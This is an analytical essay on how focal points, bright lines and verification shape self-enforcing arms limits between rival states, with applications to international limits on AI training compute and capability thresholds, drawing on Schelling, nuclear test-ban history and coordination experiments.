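# Focal points and bright lines as foundations for self-enforcing limits on AI

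## What makes a limit self-enforcing, and what is claimed for clear lines

An arms limit is an agreement, written or unwritten, under which states give up some weapon or hold it below some level. Within a country, a court can rule on a broken contract and the police can enforce the ruling, but great powers have no such authority above them. If the United States and China agreed to limit artificial intelligence and one of them broke the agreement, the other could do little but protest, retaliate or leave. So a limit between them lasts only while each government would rather keep it than break it.

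A limit is self-enforcing when each side keeps it without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, added two conditions. The parties themselves judge whether anyone has broken the terms, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement.

Some limits may survive these conditions better than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that rivals who cannot rely on a judge need limits of kind ("no nuclear weapons"), because limits of amount ("no more than so many") have no obvious stopping point. Campaigners who now ask for "red lines" in AI are assuming something similar.

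### Two states and one limit

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI system above a certain size. Each year, each state gets 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. These figures are illustrative, but their order is the usual one. In any single year, each state does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

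The prospect of future benefits can sustain the limit. Suppose each state values next year's benefits at four-fifths of this year's, and each year the other side has some chance of discovering a secret breach, after which both race permanently. Keeping the limit is then worth 15 in total. Breaking it is also worth 15 if the yearly chance of discovery is one in four, more if the chance is lower, and less if it is higher. In general, with these payoffs, the limit holds when *d*(1 + *p*) is at least 1, where *d* is the weight on next year and *p* is the yearly chance of discovery. Telser describes this comparison between the gain from a violation and the future benefits that its discovery would destroy.

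Discovery requires the other side both to see the act and to judge it a breach, which is the basic reason a line's clarity matters. Suppose the other side sees 40 per cent of secret violations in a given year. If all of those are clearly breaches, the chance of discovery is 0.4 and the limit holds. If half of the violations it sees could pass as permitted, the effective chance falls to 0.2 and the limit fails, even though the surveillance is just as good.

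The arithmetic assumes that the contest lasts many years and that no single year decides it, which may not be true of AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states in a race that one of them can win. In this simple model, stability depends on how much a sudden defection raises the defector's chance of winning. If a head start of a few months were decisive, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter defection.

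The example also leaves out some consequences of breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI projects, and on that assumption expects damage to reputation to be the main reason to comply. Some treaties do not rely on self-enforcement alone. According to *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, the best way to enforce an agreement depends on its goals and setting, and for some agreements it includes arbitration or courts. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to let a court decide how powerful its AI may be, so self-enforcement is the case worth studying.

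### The terms

A *focal point* is the option, among several that would work, that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. One of Schelling's examples is a couple who lose each other in a department store and each go to the place they expect the other to find obvious. *Salience* is the quality of standing out to all parties in the same way, so it depends on who the parties are. The centre of gravity of an irregular field is an obvious meeting place for two mathematicians and for almost nobody else.

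A *qualitative limit* forbids a kind of act or object. A *numerical limit* allows an activity up to a stated amount. A total ban is also a numerical limit of zero. A *bright line* is a limit of either type that is so clear that any informed observer would agree whether a known act breaks it. For example, a speed limit is a bright line if the speedometer works. A *borderline case* is an act that one side can claim the ban doesn't cover.

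A *firebreak* is a recognised gap between two levels of conflict or capability at which escalation can stop. The best known is between conventional and nuclear arms. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, traces it to a judgement that spread in the United States and Western Europe after 1945, that the main use of nuclear weapons was to avert wars. Two rivals can share a firebreak but place it differently. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) distinguishes firebreaks based on the means used from those based on the effects caused. A very destructive conventional attack on a homeland might cross an effects-based firebreak without crossing a means-based one.

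Two kinds of restraint can look identical from outside for decades but have different explanations. A *taboo* is a prohibition that people keep because the act feels wrong or unthinkable, and not only because it is against their interests. A *tradition of non-use* is a long record of restraint that rests on precedent and on the damage that ending it would do to a state's reputation.

For AI, the main candidate for a numerical limit is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for international agreements rely on it, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and because inspectors can count the physical chips. The proposals they reviewed would begin regulation at between 10²¹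 and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The alternative is a *capability threshold*, a limit defined by what tests show an AI system can do.

### Kind, clarity and observability

People who recommend "clear red lines" tend to recommend three properties at once. A limit may concern a kind of thing or an amount of it. It is clear, rather than vague, if observers who know all about an act would agree on whether it breaks the limit. Its *observability* is how likely the other side is to see a breach. Finke distinguishes clarity from observability when discussing the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, by pointing out that a condition can be unambiguous on paper while the signatories still lack evidence that all of them trust.

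A limit can be clear even when compliance is hard to verify, as nuclear testing shows. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground test above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. This was a very clear limit of amount, but neither side had a reliable way to measure the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that American estimates were too high because they had not properly allowed for differences in geology between the two countries' test sites, and that this led to incorrect charges of Soviet cheating. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, successful joint verification experiments later led to ratification in December 1990, sixteen years after the limit was agreed.

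The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans a kind of act outright, but countries may still disagree about how small a nuclear reaction must be to fall outside the ban. The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion, as the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis pointed out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The United States conducts experiments that start no nuclear chain reaction and considers them permitted. Lewis thinks that China and Russia may read the treaty as also allowing small chain reactions, as long as the blast is small.

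Small tests are also hard to detect. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, reported Washington's charge that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled such tests to hide them from seismic stations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) firmly denied it. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's monitoring body, can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it recorded two far smaller events that day. Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* describes an underground chemical blast that the United States set off on 30 September to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. Better detection would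 settle the dispute over what happened, but not the one over what the treaty forbids.

The nuclear test ban is not a failure, since neither the United States nor China has openly tested a weapon since the 1990s, although the treaty has never entered into force. But a ban does not always draw a bright line, and AI proposals often include bans that don't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that many AI thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker, are worded too loosely to enforce consistently. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had the same difficulty with "autonomous self-improvement".

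### The claim in three parts

The case for lines of kind is really three claims, and one of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim for clear lines is that rivals settle more easily on a limit defined by kind than on one defined by amount. They often have to find a limit by watching each other, with little or no open negotiation, and a kind stands out more than one amount among many. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling used the example of poison gas. He argued that "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when, while "no gas" raises none of them. The 150-kiloton ceiling in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits the claim only in part. A member of one of the delegations recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected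 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and that the delegation left the figure to the two countries' leaders. Any of those numbers might have served, which fits the claim. But the leaders did agree on one, so the claim can at most be that agreeing on a number takes more negotiation.

Rivals agree more readily that someone has broken a limit when it bans a kind of thing than when it caps an amount. A state slightly over a ceiling can blame a measuring error, but it has fewer excuses if it is caught with a forbidden weapon. The test ban suggests this advantage is only partial, because a state accused of breaking a ban can still argue over definitions.

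Once someone has broken a line of kind, there is no obvious next place to stop, and both sides know this beforehand. A government that exceeds a ceiling by a tenth may hope to end up with a ceiling a tenth higher, but one that uses a small nuclear weapon cannot tell what the new rule will be, or whether there will be one. The two-state example shows why this should discourage a breach. There, discovery led to a permanent race worth 1 a year. If the two states could fall back on a looser limit worth 2 a year, the chance of discovery needed to deter a breach would rise from one in four to one in two. Advocates of bright lines less often mention the drawback that if the line breaks anyway, through an accident or a misjudgement, there is no obvious looser limit to fall back on.

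Different evidence bears on each of these claims, and all of it has weaknesses. Laboratory experiments are most useful for testing convergence, because an experimenter can change how the options look and leave everything else alone, but the subjects are individuals playing for small sums. (Schelling tried his own puzzles on an "unscientific sample" and did not claim that they prove which limits last.) For recognition, there is the record of accusations under real treaties, which involves real governments but includes only the breaches that came to light. It also has a selection problem, because states may ban outright the weapons they never much wanted, and in that case the form of a ban does little to explain why it lasts. Surveys and war games can describe the same act to people under different rules, which the historical record cannot do, but the participants don't face the real stakes.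 The evidence on the next stop is the thinnest. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the most famous line offers no direct test, and the chemical and biological bans, which states have broken, supply only a few cases with many causes in each. For AI, measurement might also show whether capability has any natural gaps where a line based on a difference in kind could go. Theory bears on all three claims, but it can show only whether they follow from assumptions about rational players, and Schelling himself warned that such results might turn out to be "a good approximation of reality or a caricature".

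## Theory of why rivals settle on conspicuous limits

Schelling came to arms limits through his work on bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and its owner would accept $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. So at any price they reach, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote, "There is no resting place." His answer at that stage was that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly commit himself first. By 1960 he had another answer, that bargainers stop where both can see an obvious place to stop.

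### Agreeing without talking

Schelling's evidence was a set of puzzles. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they couldn't speak to, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. He also asked where and at what hour they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged neither. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York run to Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might well have missed each other.

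An option has to be unique as well as noticeable to serve as a focal point. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, and the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

Unlike these players, rivals want different outcomes, so Schelling changed the puzzles to set the players' interests against each other. In one, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Fifteen of the 22 people in B's position still chose heads, because a mismatch paid nothing and each player expected the other to choose heads. In another, two commanders each had to draw a line where their troops would stop, without consulting each other, and any overlap or gap meant a fight. Fourteen players on each side drew the line along the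 river, while the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

Numbers can be focal points too. Thomas Schelling told pairs of players that they earned $100 and $150 a year and had to share a $25 tax bill, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split. He also recalled that after many elaborate proposals, contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, were set at a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. Whether an option is a focal point seems to depend on whether similar options would do as well, not on whether it is a kind or an amount. None, half and 1 per cent are fairly distinct from the options near them, while 43 per cent could easily be replaced by 42 or 44.

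Schelling thought that focal points also influence people who can talk to each other. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further. If he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he has "hit the skids" and will keep going. A good stopping place is therefore one where each side can tell whether the other has stopped for good or only paused.

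### Limits in war

Enemies at war have to find limits much as the players in Schelling's games did. In the Korean War of 1950–53, an American-led United Nations force fought North Korea and China without using nuclear weapons, and the ground fighting stayed on the Korean peninsula. Schelling pointed out that the area is surrounded by water and that the Yalu River marks the main northern border, so the geographical limit hardly needed stating. Within Korea, he thought the 38th parallel had been a powerful focus for a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist", because an army could advance that far without seeming bound to go further. He read American help to the French in Indochina the same way. Washington sent equipment but no troops, and a government can convey "no troops" far more easily than "a few troops and never any more".

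Korea fits the theory less neatly than this suggests. The 38th parallel was just as conspicuous in 1950, when North Korean forces crossed it going south and United Nations forces crossed it going north. China then sent its armies across the Yalu. Conspicuous lines did not stop sides that still hoped to win, and the parallel became a plausible place to settle only once neither side expected victory.

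Poison gas in the Second World War is a clearer case. Governments could have limited gas to military targets, to defending forces or to attacks preceded by a warning, and Schelling conceded that many such rules could have been more impartial than "no gas". But each government would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind. In the version from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, he added that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, does not by itself explain the restraint. It gave the two sides an agreement they could choose to keep, and only the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it.

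Nuclear weapons were a harder test, because by 1960 the physical gap between them and conventional weapons had largely closed. Some were small enough for ground troops with modest equipment to use, and some strategists argued that these were just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling accepted that the effects could be similar but argued that nuclear weapons could still be treated as distinct. The land a hundred miles north of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet an army that crossed the border would have changed the war. Crossing would have implied that the army meant to keep going, since there was no obvious place to stop inside Soviet territory. The border worked as a limit because each side expected the other to treat it as one. Nuclear weapons were different, he argued, because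 there was a powerful tradition of treating them as different. Bows and arrows also kill people, but nobody proposes banning them because everyone expects armies to use them when it suits.

A greater variety of nuclear weapons makes "none" a better limit, because when armies can choose almost any size of blast, no particular size is a natural place to draw the line. Thomas Schelling proposed a test in which people would each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they liked, and win a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that simple all-or-nothing limits would produce matches and that rules about yields, targets or warnings would produce few or none.

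If the limit on using nuclear weapons consists of expectations, governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling thought that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even long talks about one, would probably strengthen it, and that using nuclear explosives for earthmoving in construction would weaken it. A single use in war would weaken it most. He doubted that anyone could use the weapons in one limited war and then count on the same restraint in the next.

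Schelling's advice a year later is hard to reconcile with his 1960 appendix. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo of his that went to President Kennedy in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. In it he proposed that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to bargain, choosing the number and the targets to convey a level of risk. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze thought this would end badly. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided to strike first in earnest. Nitze's objection is close to the appendix's argument that once any nuclear weapons have been used, no particular number stands out as the place to stop.

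When the United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965, it tried to send messages through the amount of force it used. According to Gavin, the Johnson administration hoped that measured, graduated attacks would change the North's incentives, and he ranks the campaign among the worst in American military history. It may have failed for reasons unrelated to whether the North understood the messages, such as how much the North wanted to win. It is also unclear how far the campaign drew on Schelling's theory. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* notes that Schelling advised John McNaughton, the assistant defence secretary, but later denied any direct influence on American policy.

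### A model in which every limit works

Salience matters only if several different limits would work, which is possible even in a simple model. Each year, two states choose how much of some dangerous activity to carry on, from 0 (none) to 1 (all they can). A state gains 1 for each unit of its own activity and loses 2 for each unit of its rival's. A state always does better by increasing its own activity, so without an agreement both choose 1 and each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1 a year. Both would be better off if they chose 0.

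Now let them adopt a common limit *L*. Each state sees what the other did at the end of the year, and it answers any breach with unlimited activity for ever. While both keep the limit, each gets *L* − 2*L* = −*L* a year. A state that breaks it does best by going all the way to 1, which brings it 1 − 2*L* that year and −1 in every later year. The comparison is then:

- gain in the year of the breach: (1 − 2*L*) − (−*L*) = 1 − *L*
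- loss in each later year: (−*L*) − (−1) = 1 − *L*

The one-off gain from breaking the limit and the yearly loss that follows are both 1 − *L*. With *d* again as the weight on next year, the later losses add up to (1 − *L*) × *d*/(1 − *d*). These losses are at least as large as the gain when *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least 1/2. This condition doesn't depend on *L*, so a total ban, a limit of 0.37 and a limit of 0.9 are all self-enforcing if the states care that much about the future, and none of them is if they care less.

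The incentive to comply therefore doesn't determine which limit the two states adopt. In this simple version they could still agree on zero, where both do best, but only because the limit has to be the same for both. If state A instead stopped altogether and state B carried on at 0.3, both would keep to that arrangement with *d* at four-fifths, although A would get −0.6 a year and B would get 0.3. Both would also keep to the reverse arrangement, which A would much prefer. Like the house buyer and the owner, they then have a range of workable bargains and opposite views about which is best. Any option that both find obvious can settle the disagreement, and "none for either of us" is a good candidate.

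### Erosion by small steps

The threat in the model is so drastic that a state might not want to carry it out. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the rival goes to 0.25. If the injured state does nothing, its yearly payoff falls from −0.2 to −0.3. If it carries out its threat and starts an open race, its payoff soon falls to −1. It will be tempted to tolerate the breach, and to do so again at 0.3 and 0.35. An open race becomes the better choice only after the rival passes 0.6.

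Matching the rival's step would be a more believable response, and in the model it is enough to deter the step. A state that goes up by 0.05 gains 0.05 for one year and then, once its rival matches the step, loses 0.05 in every later year. The step therefore leaves it worse off whenever *d* is above 1/2. But when both have reached 0.25, neither can be sure whether that is the new limit or a stage on the way to 1. A state might let a small step go because it fears starting that slide, or because it is unsure whether the rival took a step at all.

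The political scientist Dan Altman built a theory of crises around this temptation in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). In his theory, one state draws a red line to deter another, and the other looks for something it can take without crossing the line, often by a *fait accompli*, a gain it seizes before anyone can object. Four weaknesses make a red line easy to exploit in this way. It may be arbitrary, so nothing distinguishes it from a position slightly further on. It may be imprecise, so the two sides can dispute where it runs. It may be incomplete and leave another route open, as when a ban on making plutonium for bombs does not cover enriched uranium. Or it may be unverifiable, so the state that drew it can't tell whether anyone has crossed it.

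Basing a limit on kind rather than quantity mainly makes it less arbitrary. It may also make the limit more precise, if the kind is easy to define. But states can still use any route the ban leaves open, and they can hide a banned weapon as easily as one that exceeds a cap.

Altman tested the theory on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and all seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. The ambiguity may not explain all of these cases, because ambiguous land is presumably also the land that states most often want. Taking territory slice by slice in peacetime has been rare, and the Spratly Islands and the border between India and China around 1960 are among the few examples.

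The theory also assumes that both sides respect the line they are manoeuvring around, here the line against using force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of a later article by Altman, objects that neither India nor Pakistan avoids using force when it sees an opportunity.

Western support for Ukraine is a recent case of movement by steps. By September 2024, according to The Nation (2024), Ukraine was using Western tanks, F-16 fighters and army missiles, some of them against targets inside Russia, and its backers had crossed many perceived Russian red lines. Some commentators concluded that these backers could do almost anything. *Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War against Ukraine* gives a more cautious reading, in which Russia's nuclear threats had some success in limiting military aid, and flexible ground rules developed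 piecemeal around the war. Schelling's theory gives little reason to expect flexible, improvised rules to work well, so this counts somewhat against it. But the most important restraint, that NATO's armies stayed out of the fighting, was a limit of kind rather than degree.

### What salience cannot do

A focal point determines which workable limit the states settle on, but it can't make them keep a limit they would otherwise break. In the model, if *d* is below 1/2, the states will break a total ban as readily as a limit of 0.37, however well known the ban is.

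A state also cannot create a shared limit just by announcing it, because the adversary can ignore a declared red line (Altman and Powers, *When Redlines Fail*, 2022). Some lines are easier to believe in because the response seems automatic. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had first recalculated whether it was worthwhile. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision, and enforcing a new limit on a new weapon would at first be much more like that.

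Rivals may also disagree about which lines are obvious. Schelling's theory of coercion distinguishes between deterring an enemy from starting something and compelling him to stop. Arms Control Wonk (2017) notes that Chinese military texts often use one word, *weishe*, for both, although translators usually render it as "deterrence". An American official who calls a deployment "purely deterrent" may be relying on a distinction that a Chinese reader would not draw. One word is weak evidence, and it gives no reason to think the two governments would read "no nuclear weapons" differently. The risk of misunderstanding is greater for newer and finer categories, where neither side has a long record of the other's behaviour to go by.

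A limit of kind may also be easy to recognise but in the wrong place. Hymans and Gratias compare Barack Obama's red line for Iran, "no nuclear weapon", with Benjamin Netanyahu's, "no nuclear weapons capability". Both are limits of kind. Obama's allowed Iran to come close to a bomb without crossing the line. Netanyahu's, they argue, implicitly treated a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb, and a line drawn that early risks forbidding much activity that would never lead to a weapon. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb put too much weight on finding such a line. He sees in them the same preference for tangible indicators that led Americans, in their Cold War debates, to neglect what the Soviet Union wanted.

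### The case for numbers

The model so far has treated the two states as equals. If they are unequal, a total ban may be impossible to sustain even where a separate numerical limit for each state would hold. Suppose state B gains 2.5 for each unit of its own activity, perhaps because it has more catching up to do, while A still gains 1. An open race gives B 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 a year and a total ban gives it nothing, so B will break the ban however much it cares about the future. Any other common limit *L* below 1 fails too, because B gets only 0.5*L* a year, less than it gets from the race.

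If A stops altogether and B may go up to 0.4, B gets 1 a year, which is better than 0.5, and A gets −0.8, which is better than −1. Both will keep this deal if each values next year's payoff at least five-sixths as much as this year's. The deal is therefore possible, unlike the ban, although A's government would have to explain at home why it had stopped when its rival had not, and that might make the deal fail.

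Numerical limits also give negotiators room to bargain. They can trade a lower ceiling on one weapon for a higher one on another, or meet halfway between two proposals, which they can't do when the choice is between some and none. When technology or the balance of power changes, they can move a ceiling and keep the treaty, whereas Schelling feared that the tradition against nuclear use might not survive even one exception. Small breaches of a ceiling are also easier to deal with, since a state that finds its rival slightly over can go slightly over itself, or demand a correction, without giving up the whole agreement. This is useful if the excess may be only a measurement error.

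The same flexibility allows a limit to erode by small steps. After two or three revisions, both sides know that the figure can move, and each has a reason to push. Negotiators can guard against this by choosing a distinctive number, such as equal shares, a simple ratio or a round figure, all of which drew agreement in Schelling's puzzles. His tax puzzle suggests that this protection is limited. The proportional split was obvious when the players knew only two incomes, but it stopped being obvious once they also knew about family size and spending. Governments comparing arsenals have many more facts to argue over, and each will probably prefer the ones that favour its own number.

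## Laboratory experiments on focal points and uncertain thresholds

Schelling tried his puzzles informally. Economists have since run similar games in laboratories, with money at stake, changing one feature at a time to see what makes people converge. Other experiments test whether people hold back from a shared danger, both when they know where it begins and when they don't.

### Matching a stranger's choice

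*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) and a companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, studied games in which the options differed only in their labels, so a player who ignored the labels could match a partner only by luck. People are good at matching partners in these games, and *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that later experimenters have widely replicated this result.

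Matching gets harder when more than one answer stands out. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues describe, two players pooled their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10. Each then asked for a share, and both got nothing if the requests came to more than £10. When each had supplied two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one had supplied three aces and the other one, a split in proportion to the aces would have been £7.50 to £2.50, but about half the players still asked for £5. Only 12 per cent of those with three aces asked for £7.50, while 24 per cent asked for £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50.

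### When the obvious choice favours one side

In those games the players had no reason to prefer matching on one label over another. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports an experiment in which they did. People were asked to imagine that they and a stranger each had to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the Sears Tower, and would win money if they chose the same one. When both players would win the same amount, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When one would win $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got more, only about 60 per cent did. If players in both roles chose in those proportions, two strangers would match 82 per cent of the time in the equal game and 52 per cent in the unequal one, barely above the 50 per cent expected if they chose at random.

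The same thing happened with real money. Players chose between options called X and Y, and X was the more salient label. When each player got $5 for matching on either option, 76 per cent chose X, which gives two random players a 64 per cent chance of matching. Then the experimenters raised one player's payment under X and the other's under Y. An extra ten cents cut the chance of matching to 38 per cent, and with an extra $1 or $5 it was 46 or 47 per cent, all below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would give. With the larger differences, most players in each role chose the option that paid them more, so they often failed to match. With the ten-cent difference, the players who were paid more under X were less likely to choose it than the other players, which also produced mismatches. Parravano and Poulsen later ran such games with a tenth of the money and with three times as much. According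 to Isoni and colleagues, the larger stakes did not restore the label's effect when payoffs were unequal.

The wording of the game accounts for part of this failure. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, presented the same kind of conflict as a division of property. Two players sat at opposite ends of a grid with two valuable discs on it, and each secretly claimed one or both. If they claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games each player had a disc nearby, so "take the nearer one" was an obvious rule, even though it gave one player the better disc. In others, neither disc was nearer to one player than to the other.

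| Values of the two discs | Share of the money collected, near disc for each player | Share collected, no near disc |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

The obvious rule still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, and helped slightly when they were worth 8 and 3. When they were worth 10 and 1, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

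Players in these games might fail to match because one earns less than the other or because they prefer different outcomes. To separate these causes, the same research group designed a game in which one player earned more whichever way they matched, so payoffs were unequal but the players had no conflicting preferences. Inequality reduced matching less than disagreement did. Players matched less often than with equal payoffs, but more often than when they preferred different outcomes, even when one earned 17 and the other 4.

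A cap on AI training might burden China more than the United States, or the reverse, and still be fairly easy to settle on if both governments thought it the best limit available. Agreement would be harder if each preferred a different limit, say one that keeps the leader ahead and another that lets the follower catch up. The experiments suggest that the more conspicuous of the two would then have only a modest advantage, and perhaps none if the difference in burden were large. A total ban has the same problem if one side would give up far more than the other. It may help if neither government knows exactly how much a limit would burden its rival, but Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found no sign of this. Players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, and the cues had little effect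 on how often the players' choices matched.

Unlike these players, governments can talk. Isoni and colleagues described a 2014 version of the disc game in which both players could see and change their claims for 90 seconds. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they looked for the least unequal way to divide all of it. The position of the discs mattered only when several divisions were equally good on both counts, and then it influenced who got more. This is evidence against Schelling, who had expected the cues that work in silence to keep their influence in open bargaining. It also suggests that "none for either of us" might appeal to negotiators because it treats both sides alike, rather than because "none" differs in kind from "some".

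Even the appeal of equality seems to vary between countries. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, recruited over 1,000 people online, mostly from India and the United States. Participants could coordinate on either of two very unequal outcomes or on an equal one with a slightly lower total payoff. Without a prompt, they chose the equal outcome most often. When the experimenters made an unequal outcome stand out, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt, while Americans responded more when the equal outcome stood out.

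A one-sided announcement can work better than any label. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, covered in the same review, one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other gave the reverse. Without messages, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message, the figure rose to 96 per cent. Unlike a rival government, however, the second player could not reply.

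### Why an uncertain danger point changes the incentive

The players described so far only had to agree, but those in the experiments on shared danger also had to pay for restraint and could leave the cost to others. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The chips represented cuts in emissions, though the experimenters did not tell the students this.

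If everyone buys 15 chips, the group reaches 150 and each student ends with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. When a group is heading for exactly 150, a student who bought one chip fewer would save €1 but lose €15.05, so she has no reason to do it as long as she trusts the others to buy theirs.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. A group that buys 200 chips is safe, and each member ends with €30, still much better than €16. But a student who buys 19 chips instead of 20 saves €1 and loses only €0.05 in shared returns. She also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average, so she is €0.80 better off. Every other member has the same incentive, but the group as a whole loses because all ten bear the added risk.

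Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the students know the threshold is 150 but the loss may be anything from €10 to €20, falling one chip short still costs €15 on average.

The results closely matched this reasoning. With a known threshold and a known loss, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. With a known threshold and an uncertain loss, all ten groups avoided it. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Students who did not know the threshold promised more than those who did, averaging nearly 16 chips each, but bought about eight. Among students who knew the threshold, the most common purchase was 15 chips, an equal share of the 150.

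The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold may lie anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*R* and is worth €15/*R* plus the €0.05 return. A student will pay €1 for the last chip only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no more than about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with five ranges and ten groups for each range.

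| Possible threshold | Groups that were completely safe | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | none | 18% |

The break came between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers probably share those sessions, and the second is not an independent replication of the first.

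In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a repeated-round experiment with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds and could see what everyone had paid after each. Groups that knew they had to raise $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, against 42 per cent for those that knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240. Uncertainty reduced the chance much less than in the single-round games, where it fell to almost nothing. Other groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help (38 per cent), but narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 per cent. With ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be luck.

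### An agreed line above an unknown danger

AI resembles the games with an uncertain threshold but is probably harder. Nobody knows how much training compute, or what capability, would be dangerous, and nobody can give reliable odds, whereas the students could see the odds on a spinning wheel. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, added a condition in which players did not know the odds, and cooperation suffered most in that condition. The risk from AI may also rise gradually, with no sharp threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups restrained themselves more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

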